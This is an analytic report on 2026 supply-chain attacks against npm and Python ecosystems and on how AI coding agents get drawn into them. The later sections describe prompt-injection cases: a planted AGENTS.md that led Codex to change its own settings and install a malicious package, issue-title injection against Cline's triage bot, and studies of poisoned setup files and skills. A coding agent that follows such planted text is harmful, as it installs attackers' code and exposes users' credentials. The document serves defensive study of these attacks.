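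In March, before the cycle reached TanStack, a single stolen access key let the group poison five software ecosystems in five days, according to the security company Flare's *Unmasking TeamPCP* (2026). One of the affected packages had 95 million downloads a month. Larsen and colleagues list LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models, among that month's targets. Later in March, the group attacked a Python package from the communications company Telnyx (Poireault, 2026, *TeamPCP Targets Telnyx Package in Latest Software Supply Chain Attack*).

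On 26 August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that the authorities allege both were "principal participants" in TeamPCP. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, puts the number of organisations compromised in the case at more than 1,000, and Waqas (2026), in *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks*, reports over 500,000 exposed credentials.

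The attacks continued after the arrests. Two days after the charges, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) described ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported a further case in September. These attacks may not be the work of the same people. Krebs notes that the source code of one version of the worm appeared online in May, so anyone could have used it since then, and its presence in a package no longer identifies the attacker.

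### What happened at OpenAI

Both attacks reached OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), an automated process for signing the company's macOS apps downloaded and ran the malicious Axios version. The process had access to the certificate that lets a Mac confirm that an app comes from OpenAI. The apps included ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, so anyone who stole the certificate could have passed off malware as a genuine OpenAI coding agent.

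OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, mainly because of the order of events in the process. It replaced the certificate anyway, and macOS users had to update their apps by 8 May. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. It blamed its own configuration, which did not fix the exact version of a component and had no cooldown, a rule that rejects package versions newer than a set age. The malicious Axios versions were available for less than three hours, so a one-day cooldown would have kept them out.

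The TanStack attack came three days after the May deadline. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two employees' devices and took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. Those repositories also held signing certificates, so OpenAI replaced the certificates and asked macOS users to update again by 12 June. The company had been introducing cooldowns since the Axios attack, but the two devices did not have them yet. OpenAI again found no evidence of harm to user data or products.

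These are the company's own conclusions, although it hired an outside forensics firm in both cases. Other victims faced extortion. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, traced a ransom incident to the TanStack attack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) concludes that the intruders got no further than the company's GitHub environment.

### Why these releases lasted hours and not weeks

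When attackers borrow or steal a maintainer's trusted status, the real maintainer can object. At Axios, the deleted reports alarmed a second maintainer, and Saayman later confirmed that he had not deleted them. At XZ Utils and event-stream, the attacker was a legitimate maintainer, so nobody could say that the malicious release had come from an impostor. This probably explains some of why the malicious release lasted 34 days at XZ and less than three hours at Axios. Another reason may be that more security companies were watching new npm releases by 2026. The Axios attackers seem to have expected to have little time, since they prepared everything in advance and published within minutes.

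The repairs also differed. Saayman reset all his devices and credentials. That would have done little at TanStack, where the weakness was in the build system and the maintainers had to change how it handled outsiders' code. Collin's repair of XZ took much longer because he had to recheck the work he had accepted from Jia Tan in good faith.

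## Useful packages that later turned malicious

An attacker can become a maintainer without deceiving or stealing from an existing one by publishing a new package. The package has to be useful, but nobody has to approve its author first. Unlike Axios, it also has no second maintainer to raise the alarm.

### codexui-android: a working tool that stole logins

codexui-android is an npm package that lets people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from a web browser. Eriksen, in *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*, a report for the security company Aikido, describes a polished tool under active development, with 27,000 downloads a week. It did what its description promised. It also sent each user's Codex login to a server outside OpenAI.

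The Hacker News notes that Codex can store login details in a file on the user's computer, and that OpenAI tells users to treat this file like a password. The package read the file every time it started. The most valuable item was the refresh token, which lets a program stay logged in without asking the user again. Eriksen writes that this token doesn't expire, so a thief could keep using the account until the victim revoked the token. Corgea, another security company, points out that uninstalling the package was therefore not enough to stop the thief's access. It adds that a developer's Codex account may also give access to an employer's private code.

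The malicious code was only in the files published on npm, not in the project's public source on GitHub, so a careful user who read the source before installing would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the published files with the source would have exposed the added code.

The same author offered two Android apps that fetched the newest version of the package from npm when they ran. One had more than 50,000 downloads and the other more than 10,000. Google's review of the apps could not establish whether they were safe, because the apps downloaded the harmful code later. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads has been quietly* adds the app downloads to the package's weekly downloads to describe the scale of the attack. That sum probably counts some people twice, since the apps downloaded the package, and it mixes a weekly figure with totals. Nobody has published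 a count of stolen logins.

### When the theft began

Accounts conflict on when the package turned malicious. According to the npm records that Corgea reproduces, it appeared on 10 April 2026, and Aikido reported it 47 days later, on 27 May. Eriksen writes that it was live for about a month without problems and then stole logins for about a month, but two full months don't fit into 47 days. Daniel Vaughan's *The codexui-android Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the change to around 10 May, a month after release. Counting back a month from Aikido's report gives 27 April.

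The earlier date is more likely. Eriksen twice mentions a month of theft, which Aikido could check by examining the published versions. The version numbers are also evidence for it. The first release was 0.1.72 and the theft started with 0.1.82, so at most ten versions were clean. Snyk lists 45 versions, the last from 26 May. If the theft had begun on 10 May, the package's author would have published at most ten versions in the first month and at least 35 in the next 17 days. That is possible, but a start in late April, about two and a half weeks after release, would mean a less abrupt change of pace.

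The project was older than the package. SourcePulse's *codexUI*, a profile from around late April, describes a two-month-old GitHub project with 331 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The author had also published an earlier package, which appears in Socket's *@friuns/codexui*. If the whole project was preparation, it took about two months rather than two weeks.

It is less clear whether the author planned the theft from the start. The Hacker News reports that on 12 April, two days after the first release, somebody registered the internet domain that received the logins. This looks like early planning, but the author also used the domain's name in the Android apps and on a social media profile, so the domain may have begun as part of an ordinary brand.

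When Aikido asked for comment, the author first said they had lost access to their npm account and asked Aikido to get the package removed. They then replaced this with a statement that they were investigating internally, had started removing the "affected functionality" and had shared no credentials with third parties. The first reply implies that the account was compromised. That fits badly with the second reply, because someone locked out of an account can't remove anything from its packages, and with the author's use of the domain that received the tokens. A leftover comment in the published code also shows that sending the tokens was deliberate. The evidence suggests the author was responsible but doesn't prove who wrote the code.

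This author also had more to lose than Jia Tan, who existed only as an online identity. Eriksen found a mobile game with more than five million installs published under the same developer name. The game contained none of the malicious code.

### postmark-mcp: fifteen clean versions in two days

The codexui-android attack targeted people who use a coding agent. An earlier package, postmark-mcp, gave agents a harmful tool. It was an MCP server on npm that let AI agents send emails through Postmark, a service that sends emails for other companies' software.

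The security company Koi found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 of the package worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server. Postmark likewise describes an attacker who built trust over 15 versions before adding the backdoor. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

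The developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September (The Hacker News, 2025). The clean versions were therefore current for about two days, hardly enough time for anyone to come to rely on them. Koi's account suggests a much longer period of trust. It describes a tool as trusted as its users' morning coffee and warns of packages that stay legitimate for months.

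Most of the package's credibility must have come from elsewhere, through Postmark's reputation and the developer's own. The developer had copied Postmark's genuine code from GitHub and published it under the same name on npm, where Postmark had not published a server. Koi reports that the developer used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. The Hacker News counts 31 other packages from the same account.

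An agent using the tool had little chance of noticing the theft, because the tool sent each email as requested and accurately confirmed that it had gone out. The stolen copies could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package, but calls this a guess. It starts with 1,500 weekly downloads and assumes that one in five led to active use, each by a separate organisation. The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads in total. As with Axios, the number of victims could be far smaller than estimates based on downloads.

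Koi says its automated monitoring caught the change as soon as version 1.0.16 introduced it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, Koi's report came out on 25 September, so that version was live for about eight days. The developer did not answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but copies already on users' computers kept forwarding emails.

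### PromptMink: a clean package around a harmful one

An author who uses a package to steal risks losing both the package and its reputation, but the attackers behind PromptMink found a way to keep the reputation.

PromptMink is the security company ReversingLabs' name for a family of malware aimed at cryptocurrency projects. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, counts 60 packages and more than 300 versions in seven months, mostly on npm. The attackers used two layers of packages. An outer package offered a genuine function for cryptocurrency work and had no malicious code of its own. Most of its many dependencies were popular and harmless, but a few were inner packages that stole data. Installing the outer package automatically installed the inner ones.

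One outer package, @solana-launchpad/sdk, was named after Solana, a blockchain on which people issue and trade digital coins. It appeared in September 2025, and its first two versions had no harmful dependency. The third added an inner package called @hash-validator/v2. ReversingLabs detected that package as malicious from 25 September, and npm removed it on 7 October. The same day, the attackers published identical code as @validate-sdk/v2. They then released a new version of the outer package that depended on it.

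The attackers reacted just as quickly in November. An inner package used by a different outer package disappeared from npm a few days before the security company JFrog described part of the campaign on 20 November. That day, the attackers updated the outer package to use @validate-sdk/v2 as well. In March 2026 they added another inner package to @solana-launchpad/sdk.

Splitting the attack between an outer and an inner package works because a package's reputation is tied to its name. People and agents judge a package by its age, documentation, number of releases and the projects that already use it. The inner package needs none of this because nobody chooses it directly. When npm removed an inner package, the attackers could publish its code again within hours, and the outer package kept its history.

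The attackers who compromised event-stream and Axios also put their harmful code in a separate dependency, but they added that dependency to established packages that other people had built. PromptMink's operators built the outer packages themselves, so no genuine maintainer could object to the new dependency.

Removing every package that depends on a malicious one would take down the outer packages, but it would also take down innocent projects that had adopted them.

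The harm grew over the seven months. The first inner packages collected configuration files, where programmers often keep passwords and access keys. Later versions also gave the attackers remote access to some victims' computers, and by late March 2026 the attackers were copying entire projects, including source code. They evidently used language models. One package's documentation still contained a model's question about what to do next, and the comments in other files read like a model's explanations.

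### The commit that listed Claude as co-author

On 28 February 2026, a commit added a PromptMink package to openpaw-graveyard, an agent that trades cryptocurrency on its own. The commit listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The company Purple Squirrel Media had published the agent, apparently for a programming contest.

Pezo writes in his introduction that a coding agent added "a malicious package". His more detailed account shows that the commit added @solana-launchpad/sdk, which then brought in @validate-sdk/v2. This makes the mistake easier to understand, because someone who inspected the code of @solana-launchpad/sdk would have found some ordinary cryptocurrency functions, and would have had to inspect its dependency to find the problem.

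But @solana-launchpad/sdk had already depended on harmful code for about five months when the agent chose it, and ReversingLabs had been detecting the current inner package since October. Checking the full dependency list against the company's public results could therefore have stopped the installation. In Pezo's demonstration, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI advised against the package after he connected it to ReversingLabs' database. The demonstration promotes the company's own service and uses a package that its analysts had already identified, so it provides little evidence of how an agent would handle an unknown one.

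The co-author label also doesn't show who chose the package. It shows that Claude took part in the change, but a person may have asked for this particular package or approved it after looking at the alternatives. The malicious code could give the attackers access to the wallets of people who ran the trading agent. Pezo reports no confirmed thefts from these users.

### Who was behind PromptMink

ReversingLabs attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. The company had already blamed the group for an operation in which fake recruiters sent programmers coding tests that contained malicious packages. Pezo lists four clues: the hosting service the attackers used, their focus on cryptocurrency, how they organised the servers that received stolen data, and their persistence with a single package for six months.

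Some of these clues are weaker than others, since many criminals want cryptocurrency and anyone can use the same hosting service. The structure of the servers is more specific, as is the overlap Pezo describes with other campaigns that researchers attribute to North Korea. Together the clues make the attribution plausible, but it rests mainly on one company's comparison with its own earlier findings, whereas Google and Microsoft each had separate data in the Axios case.

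### Whether AI agents were the intended targets

Pezo suggests that the real targets "might have been the AI coding agents" looking for packages to suit their tasks. The claim is firmer elsewhere in the article, where a question-and-answer section starts from the premise that PromptMink targets agents. According to the introduction, the packages have deceived agents more successfully than humans.

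ReversingLabs cites the documentation as one of two kinds of evidence. The attackers published a very large number of packages, each with a detailed description promoting how well it does its job. An agent that searches by reading descriptions might prefer a package that seems to match its task perfectly.

An AI agent was involved in both known cases of adoption. The first user ReversingLabs found was Zora, an AI agent that was posting in January 2026 on Moltbook, a website where AI agents talk to one another. Zora wrote that it had created a digital coin and that @solana-launchpad/sdk had a function it needed. The second user was the trading agent with the Claude commit.

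The documentation is weak evidence that the attackers meant to target AI agents. They used language models to produce their packages, and models tend to write long, confident descriptions even when nobody asks for them. The same text would appeal to a human programmer in a hurry. Publishing many packages is equally useful against people, since it gives programmers more chances to find one and gives the attackers more replacements when npm removes something.

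Pezo's own findings also suggest that the attackers had human developers in mind. He writes that the outer packages generally target Web3 developers, who build software on blockchains. Some packages imitate the names of popular ones, an old method that exploits human mistakes, although it can mislead agents too. The group that ReversingLabs blames had previously approached human programmers with fake job interviews, so it would be natural for it to try a different lure on the same kind of victim.

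The two cases of adoption show that agents can end up using these packages, but not that agents are more likely to do so than people, because agents' choices are unusually visible. Zora announced its choice on a public website, and Claude's name was in the commit. A human programmer who installed the same package in a private project would have left no public trace, and one who discovered the theft might have kept quiet about it. Nobody can say which group the attackers deceived more often without knowing how many people installed the packages.

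Pezo also points out that attackers can test their bait on a model before publishing it, which they can hardly do with a particular human victim. This is an advantage, but he gives no evidence that PromptMink's operators used it.

Better evidence could settle whether the attackers designed these descriptions to appeal to coding agents. The most direct evidence would be notes or test records, seized from the attackers, showing that they tried different descriptions on agents and kept the ones that worked. A fuller list of projects that used the packages would also help, especially if it recorded whether a person or an agent had proposed adding the package to each project. Researchers could also test whether agents prefer these descriptions to ordinary ones written by a model for harmless packages. A strong preference would make deliberate design more likely.

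For now, human developers seem the more likely original target, because the campaign began in September 2025, four months before the first known use by an agent. The attackers may have noticed agents later or reached them by accident. They may also not have cared whether a person or an agent ran the install command, since the stolen keys were worth the same.

### What a clean history proves about the next version

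A patient attacker's package has the same clean history as an honest author's until the attacker acts. A clean history therefore lowers the odds of malice only to the extent that attackers are unwilling to wait that long. Suppose, for illustration, that one new package in 1,000 comes from an attacker, and that only one attacker in ten is willing to behave well for three months. Among the packages that are still clean after three months, about one in 10,000 belongs to an attacker.

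This is why how long a package has been clean matters more than how many clean versions it has had. Almost any attacker can wait two days, so the clean versions of postmark-mcp should have reassured nobody, whether there were 15 or 50. Three clean years would rule out many more attackers, though not one as patient as Jia Tan.

Expected harm can rise even as the chance of malice falls. If the number of people using the package in the example grew twentyfold during the three months, the expected number of victims would double despite the tenfold drop in the odds of malice. Popularity also gives an attacker more reason to act.

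The calculation also assumes that the same people remain in control. event-stream's honest history under Dominic Tarr was no evidence about right9ctrl, and Axios's record was just as genuine when someone else used Saayman's account. A history also covers only the files that somebody examined. PromptMink's outer packages could have passed an inspection of their own code at every release, and the public source of codexui-android stayed clean throughout.

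Earlier versions of a package are most useful as a basis for comparison. Koi's system flagged postmark-mcp because version 1.0.16 behaved differently from earlier ones, and the change was only one line. In @solana-launchpad/sdk, the equivalent change was one new dependency in the third release.

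## Planted instructions that agents follow

Comparing a new version of a package with earlier ones can expose changes to its code. But a coding agent also acts on ordinary text, and someone who controls that text can sometimes make the agent do harm without changing any code.

### Why text can act like code

A language model does not separate commands from data, so anything in its context window can affect what it does next. A word processor, by contrast, can open a letter about deleting files without deleting anything, because it only displays the text.

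Developers mark which parts of a model's input come from the user, and they train the model to give those parts priority. This makes the model more likely to ignore a command on a web page but doesn't guarantee it, because the marks are only one more input that affects what the model does. The marks help even less with instruction files, because they can show that text came from a file in the project but not who wrote the file or whether the user has read it.

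The model also depends on the program around it, which *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) calls the harness. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. The harness runs the commands that the model chooses. It also reads configuration files, some of which can make it run a command at startup or send the model's requests to a different server.

A model can refuse to follow a planted instruction, and better training can make refusal more likely. The model can't refuse a planted configuration file, because the harness acts on the file without any input from the model. Some attacks use text to get the model to change the configuration, so they need the model to comply only once.

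### The instruction file aimed at Codex

An attack of this kind came to light in October 2026. Software from Forever Security stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a malicious npm package. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the attempt to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes and targeted OpenAI's Codex.

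The software recognised the package, function-color, but not the file's text. The package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years before researchers described it publicly. The same check might have missed a file that named an unknown package.

Forever Security could not find out how the file had reached the computer, as David (2026) also points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*. Its headline nevertheless refers to attackers dropping such files from the web. The company showed that this is possible. A website can save a text file to the Downloads folder without a click, and the researchers ran the whole attack from their own page. But the customer could have received the file another way, such as inside a downloaded archive.

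Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, explains that Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a folder it trusts, and that it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. In the researchers' tests, Codex changed its own settings, then installed the package. The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session, in any project, would run the attacker's command.

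Codex did this in more than 90% of attempts. Most of the tests used a harmless stand-in for the malicious package, and the researchers ran the real one once, on an isolated virtual machine. They also wrote a file meant to make Claude Code change a setting so that the user's login token would go to a server they controlled. Claude made the change about half the time. The attacks differed, so the two rates don't show which product is safer, but the researchers did find Claude much harder to fool. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, so in practice the attack's success would depend partly on whether that person agreed.

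Forever Security reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. If those customers are companies, as they appear to be from its article, the figure could reflect just one employee at each company counted. Forever Security also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because agents that follow instruction files are working as intended. This seems too pessimistic, because developers could design agents not to treat Downloads as a trusted folder.

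### The Cline release that installed another agent

In the Forever Security case, the planted text reached a user's agent. Planted text may also have played a part in an attack on Cline, an open source coding agent, but the agent in that case worked for the project's maintainers.

On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing key to release a version of Cline's command-line tool on npm. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it was available for about eight hours and that the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that runs on the user's computer. Cline's maintainers found no other changes. They released a clean version, cancelled the key and moved to trusted publishing.

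The harm was small because OpenClaw is a genuine program and the installation didn't start its background service. Microsoft saw a slight rise in OpenClaw installations that day. OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) files the release under malicious code but describes OpenClaw itself as non-malicious. The attacker could run any command on thousands of computers, and it remains unknown why they used this access to install software that people were already choosing for themselves.

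The security researcher Adnan Khan had earlier found a way to attack Cline through planted text. Since December 2025, Cline had used Claude to sort new issues, which are problem reports that anyone with a GitHub account can submit. Khan found that Claude had far more access than this job required. An instruction in an issue's title could lead it to run commands, and an attacker could then steal the project's publishing keys.

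The Hacker News writes that this is what happened, although it also calls the attacker unknown and documents only the use of a stolen key. Khan's route is a plausible explanation because it led to keys of the right kind and was known before the attack, but publishing keys can also leak in other ways. Prompt injection is therefore only the likely cause of the confirmed theft.

### Configuration files and a tampered extension

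Malicious software already running on a computer can change an agent's configuration without a model having to follow a planted instruction. Some of the npm worms of 2026 did this. Like the worm in the TanStack packages, they arrived in software that people or automated systems had installed. Changing the configuration could let them run again whenever the user opened the agent, though it played no part in how they first got in. Removing the infected package would then not be enough, because the changed configuration would still be there.

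Attackers can also use the configuration to intercept an agent's traffic. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) describes npm packages that redirected AI agents' requests to the attackers' services, stole data from Windows computers, and installed a backdoor on Macs.

On 29 October 2026, attackers tampered with part of an agent itself. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has a marketplace for other companies' extensions. For about 11 hours, some users who requested Anthropic's Claude Code extension there could receive a malicious copy. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, at most 5,000 users were exposed. Anthropic had not published the copy, and it never appeared in Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace. *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace*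 (2026), by the security company Socket, examined the registry records and the first claims about how the extension had spread.

The attacker got in through a series of stolen credentials. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it, and Fireworks exposed the key. The attacker used it to copy records of coding agent sessions, a few of which contained other people's keys and passwords. With these, the attacker reached some of Cursor's internal tools and eventually obtained a credential for the store of ready copies that served the marketplace. An agent that handles a password may leave it in the session record, a risk that is easy to overlook.

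The extension tried to give the attacker permanent remote access to the computer. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that this failed on most machines because turning on remote login requires administrator rights. The extension still added the attacker's login key, installed scripts that kept running after its removal, and sent out details about the computer. Cursor says it discovered the intrusion through its own monitoring and immediately removed the extension. Its first notice listed one affected version, and the update two weeks later listed two.

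The extension in the Cursor case was ordinary malicious code that didn't rely on prompt injection, so better resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference.

### Whose trust the attackers used

None of these attackers is known to have earned trust first. The Cline attacker stole a key, while the Cursor attacker used stolen credentials to exploit trust in Anthropic's name and in Cursor as a distributor. The file that Forever Security found relied on the customer's trust in a folder. Its author is unknown and could have had earlier contact with the customer, but there is no evidence of that. The function-color campaign went unnoticed for two years, but the attackers didn't earn trust in that time because nobody came to rely on them.

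These incidents show that agents can act on text whose author they know nothing about, so an attacker may not need a good reputation. Reputation matters more when the attacker has to get the text into a project that other people control, or into a skill that users must choose to install. The incidents don't show that attackers who build trust slowly have started to plant instructions for agents.

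### Setup documents that lead to the wrong package

Bagmar and Saraf tested how agents respond to misleading text already in a project. They built small Python projects with working code and put a trap in each one, usually in the setup instructions or a list of dependencies. The traps pointed to wrongly named packages, untrusted registries or versions with known security flaws. They then asked each agent to install everything the project needed and check that it worked.

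They tested nine pairings of harness and model in 12 scenarios. They ran each pairing 10 times in most scenarios, and 30 times in five scenarios that used ten different packages with three runs each. An agent passed only if it avoided the trap or warned about it before installing anything. In a few comparison projects without traps, every agent installed the right packages and gave no false warnings.

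The agents caught obvious misspellings in 268 of 270 runs. They did much less consistently when a wrong name looked like a reasonable spelling of the real one, or when the name was right but the package came from an untrusted registry. The table gives the number of runs in which each pairing caught the problem in time.

| Harness and model | Plausible wrong name (of 30) | Untrusted registry on the web (of 10) | Untrusted registry named in a dependency list (of 10) |
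|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 0 | 6 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 0 | 2 |
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Bagmar and Saraf tried four source attacks on nine pairings. In 10 of the 36 combinations, all involving Claude models, the agent caught the attack every time. These results are slightly better than their conclusion that agents miss untrusted sources almost everywhere.

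No pairing refused a version with a known security flaw. Opus 4.8 mentioned the flaw afterwards in 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code and 15 of 30 with Copilot CLI. In 68 of the 91 runs where an agent installed a wrongly named package, it also pointed out the problem afterwards, when malicious code could already have run. Such a warning might reassure a user even though it came too late.

However, every agent refused in all 90 runs where only an error message suggested the package. The agents seem to trust a project's setup files more than a program's output, which is usually sensible but helps an attacker who can edit those files.

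The same model could behave very differently in another harness. On the same project, Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted registry in all 10 runs with Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 with Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 missed a different untrusted registry in every run with Claude Code but caught it in every run with Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause before it runs a command, and the second to security guidance in Copilot CLI's built-in instructions. These explanations are reasonable, but the harnesses differ in several ways, so the comparison shows only that the harness matters.

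Adding security advice to the request helped the three Codex models catch the registry named in a dependency list. They caught it in 0% of runs without advice and 93% with the most specific advice, with 15 runs at each level. The same advice didn't help with package versions that had known flaws, because it didn't mention versions. Advice about versions raised Sonnet's success with one flawed package from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10.

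A separate program that checked names, sources and versions before installation caught 10 of the 11 scenarios it was designed for. It also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages. Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge that they tested the program on the attacks it was built to catch, so it would probably do worse against new ones.

### Skills that sway package choice

A skill can influence an agent's work for as long as it stays installed, while a setup document affects one project. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied skills altered to make a model prefer a package chosen by the attacker. They tested open models, including versions of Llama, Phi and Qwen, and measured how often the package appeared in the code or installation commands the models wrote. They report that the method was highly effective, worked across models and was hard to detect with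 the scanners they tried. Their experiments stopped before installation, so they don't show how often an agent would have installed the package.

Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmless Yet Harmful*, used skills that made models invent package names more often, even though the skills named no package and contained no openly malicious instruction. An attacker could then register a name that models often invented and wait for somebody to install the package. The researchers didn't register any names.

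The model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B invented a package in 3.5% of its answers on the main set of tasks when it used an ordinary skill from a public marketplace, and in 57.8% when it used the altered skill. A skill developed on this model also raised GPT-5's rate from 1.3% to 29.3%.

Hsu and colleagues then tested whether agents in three harnesses would run the installation commands. Agents given the ordinary skill tried to install an invented package in 1% to 3% of cases. With the altered skill, they did so in 91% of cases in Claude Code, 82% in OpenHands and 60% in OpenCode. The rates were 28% to 43% with a less conspicuous version of the altered skill.

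The 91% figure for Claude Code probably doesn't measure a Claude model's behavior. Claude Code is a harness that can run other models, and the paper states that its experiments use Qwen2.5-Coder-32B unless it names another model, which it doesn't do here.

Review before installation offered little protection. Of six scanning methods, only one flagged the altered skills, and the researchers later produced a version that it also missed. Another scanner rated the ordinary skill as high risk and the altered ones as low risk. Ten computer science students judged the skills without knowing which had been altered. Five would have enabled the more obvious altered skill, and all ten would have enabled the subtler one.

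Limiting the agent to an allowlist of packages approved in advance reduced the rate of invented packages to zero, but it also blocks useful packages that aren't on the list. Checking whether a package existed made almost no difference in the experiment, which is odd because blocking every missing package should have stopped all these installations. Even a perfect check would stop helping once an attacker had registered the invented name.

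### From laboratory rates to everyday use

These experiments measure what happens after an agent has received the planted text. The risk to a user also depends on how often agents receive such text. For example, if one project in 10,000 contained a planted instruction and agents followed it half the time, a user who opened a random project would face a risk of one in 20,000. Nobody knows how common planted instructions really are. The 90% rate for Codex comes from repeated tests of a file that Forever Security reported finding on one customer's computer.

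Approval prompts should lower the rates further, but probably by less than their designers would like. Bagmar and Saraf let three of their four harnesses run commands without approval, and they counted what the agent did, not what a careful person might have stopped. Someone who reads each command could notice a strange package name or web address. They would be less likely to notice a registry named in a dependency list, because the command may refer only to the list. In everyday use, people may also approve commands without reading them or leave the decision to Claude Code's automated classifier. None of these experiments tested that classifier or measured how often people reject commands.

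The choice of model makes a large difference too. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught every kind of trap in Bagmar and Saraf's study except versions with known flaws. The Qwen model behind most of the skill results is much older and weaker, so its rates are a poor guide to what the best current agents would do. But newer models won't necessarily solve the problem everywhere, since GPT-5.5 missed most of the source attacks and Opus did worse in a different harness.

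Stronger defences against explicit malicious instructions may not stop less obvious ones. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study by Qu and colleagues in which explicit instructions never succeeded against well-defended coding agents, but the same harmful content succeeded in 11.6% to 33.5% of attempts when it was part of documentation that the agent reused.

An attacker who reaches many people doesn't need a high success rate. If a planted instruction worked on only 2% of 5,000 users, it would still compromise 100 of them.

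## How agents choose packages

Most projects probably contain no planted instructions, but an agent working on them still has to decide which packages to install. The owner of the web shop asked for PDF invoices and probably didn't name a package. To choose one, the agent can use the model's memory, the project's files, search results and package authors' descriptions.

### What the agent has to go on

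A model's memory comes from its training data, which contains far more about popular packages than obscure ones. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) tested models outside agent tools and found that each used only 32 to 39 different Python libraries across hundreds of varied tasks. The three most common libraries were the same for every model.

Agents have similar habits when they start with a nearly empty project. Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, reports that rewording a request left Claude Code's choice unchanged about 76% of the time. A new model can make different choices, though. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the database library Drizzle over its older rival Prisma in all 29 JavaScript cases Ong counted, which Ong attributes to newer training data.

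An established project's existing files narrow the agent's choice. Claude Code's built-in instructions, which Ong quotes, tell the model to use libraries the project already has. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a report by Ong's company Amplifying, describes tests of Claude Fable 5 on four small starter projects in June 2026. The most common choice changed with the project in 13 of 20 categories, such as file storage or testing. Some of these differences were unavoidable because a Python project can't normally use a JavaScript package.

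The agent may also decide it doesn't need a package. Fable 5 wrote its own code in 21.4% of its choices, compared with 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same requests. Code the agent writes may have faults, but it doesn't add another maintainer the user has to trust.

Agents can check their memory against a registry or a search engine, but they don't always do so. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents programming tasks that didn't mention any package. On the Java tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 consulted the main Java registry before writing the dependency file in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 14 of 30. A lookup didn't always help. DeepSeek twice used a search service with outdated listings, and once it found the newest version but chose an older one "for predictability".

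A search also leads the agent to descriptions, and it is unclear how much these affect its choice. Lulla and Zhang (2026) knew of no controlled experiment on what makes an agent import a library instead of writing the code itself. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* describes their plan for one, which will test Claude Code and Codex with different instruction files, skills and permissions, and measure how often agents tell the user about a new package.

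### What an outsider can influence

A package's author fully controls its description, so the polished documentation of the PromptMink packages could have appealed to agents, whether or not the attackers intended it to. Outsiders have less control over search results, but they can publish pages for a search engine to find.

An outsider normally can't change a project's files unless a maintainer accepts the change or a user copies a template. Skills that influence package choice must also get onto the user's computer first. Bagmar and Saraf found that agents tend to install what a project's setup documents list, so such text can strongly influence what they install once it is in place.

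An agent's memory of its training data is the hardest to influence. Ong estimates that a company can publish an instruction file or skill in days and improve its documentation in weeks, but needs months or years to become prominent in training data. Ong's advice is for companies that want agents to choose their products, and Amplifying sells measurements to such companies. The estimates are rough, but the ranking from fastest to slowest is believable.

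An agent that relies on memory is fairly unlikely to pick a new package from an unknown author. This does not protect against an attacker who takes over a package that models already favour. Lulla and Zhang point out that an agent with fixed preferences repeats them in many projects, which multiplies the benefits and risks of the libraries it prefers.

### Known flaws in the versions agents choose

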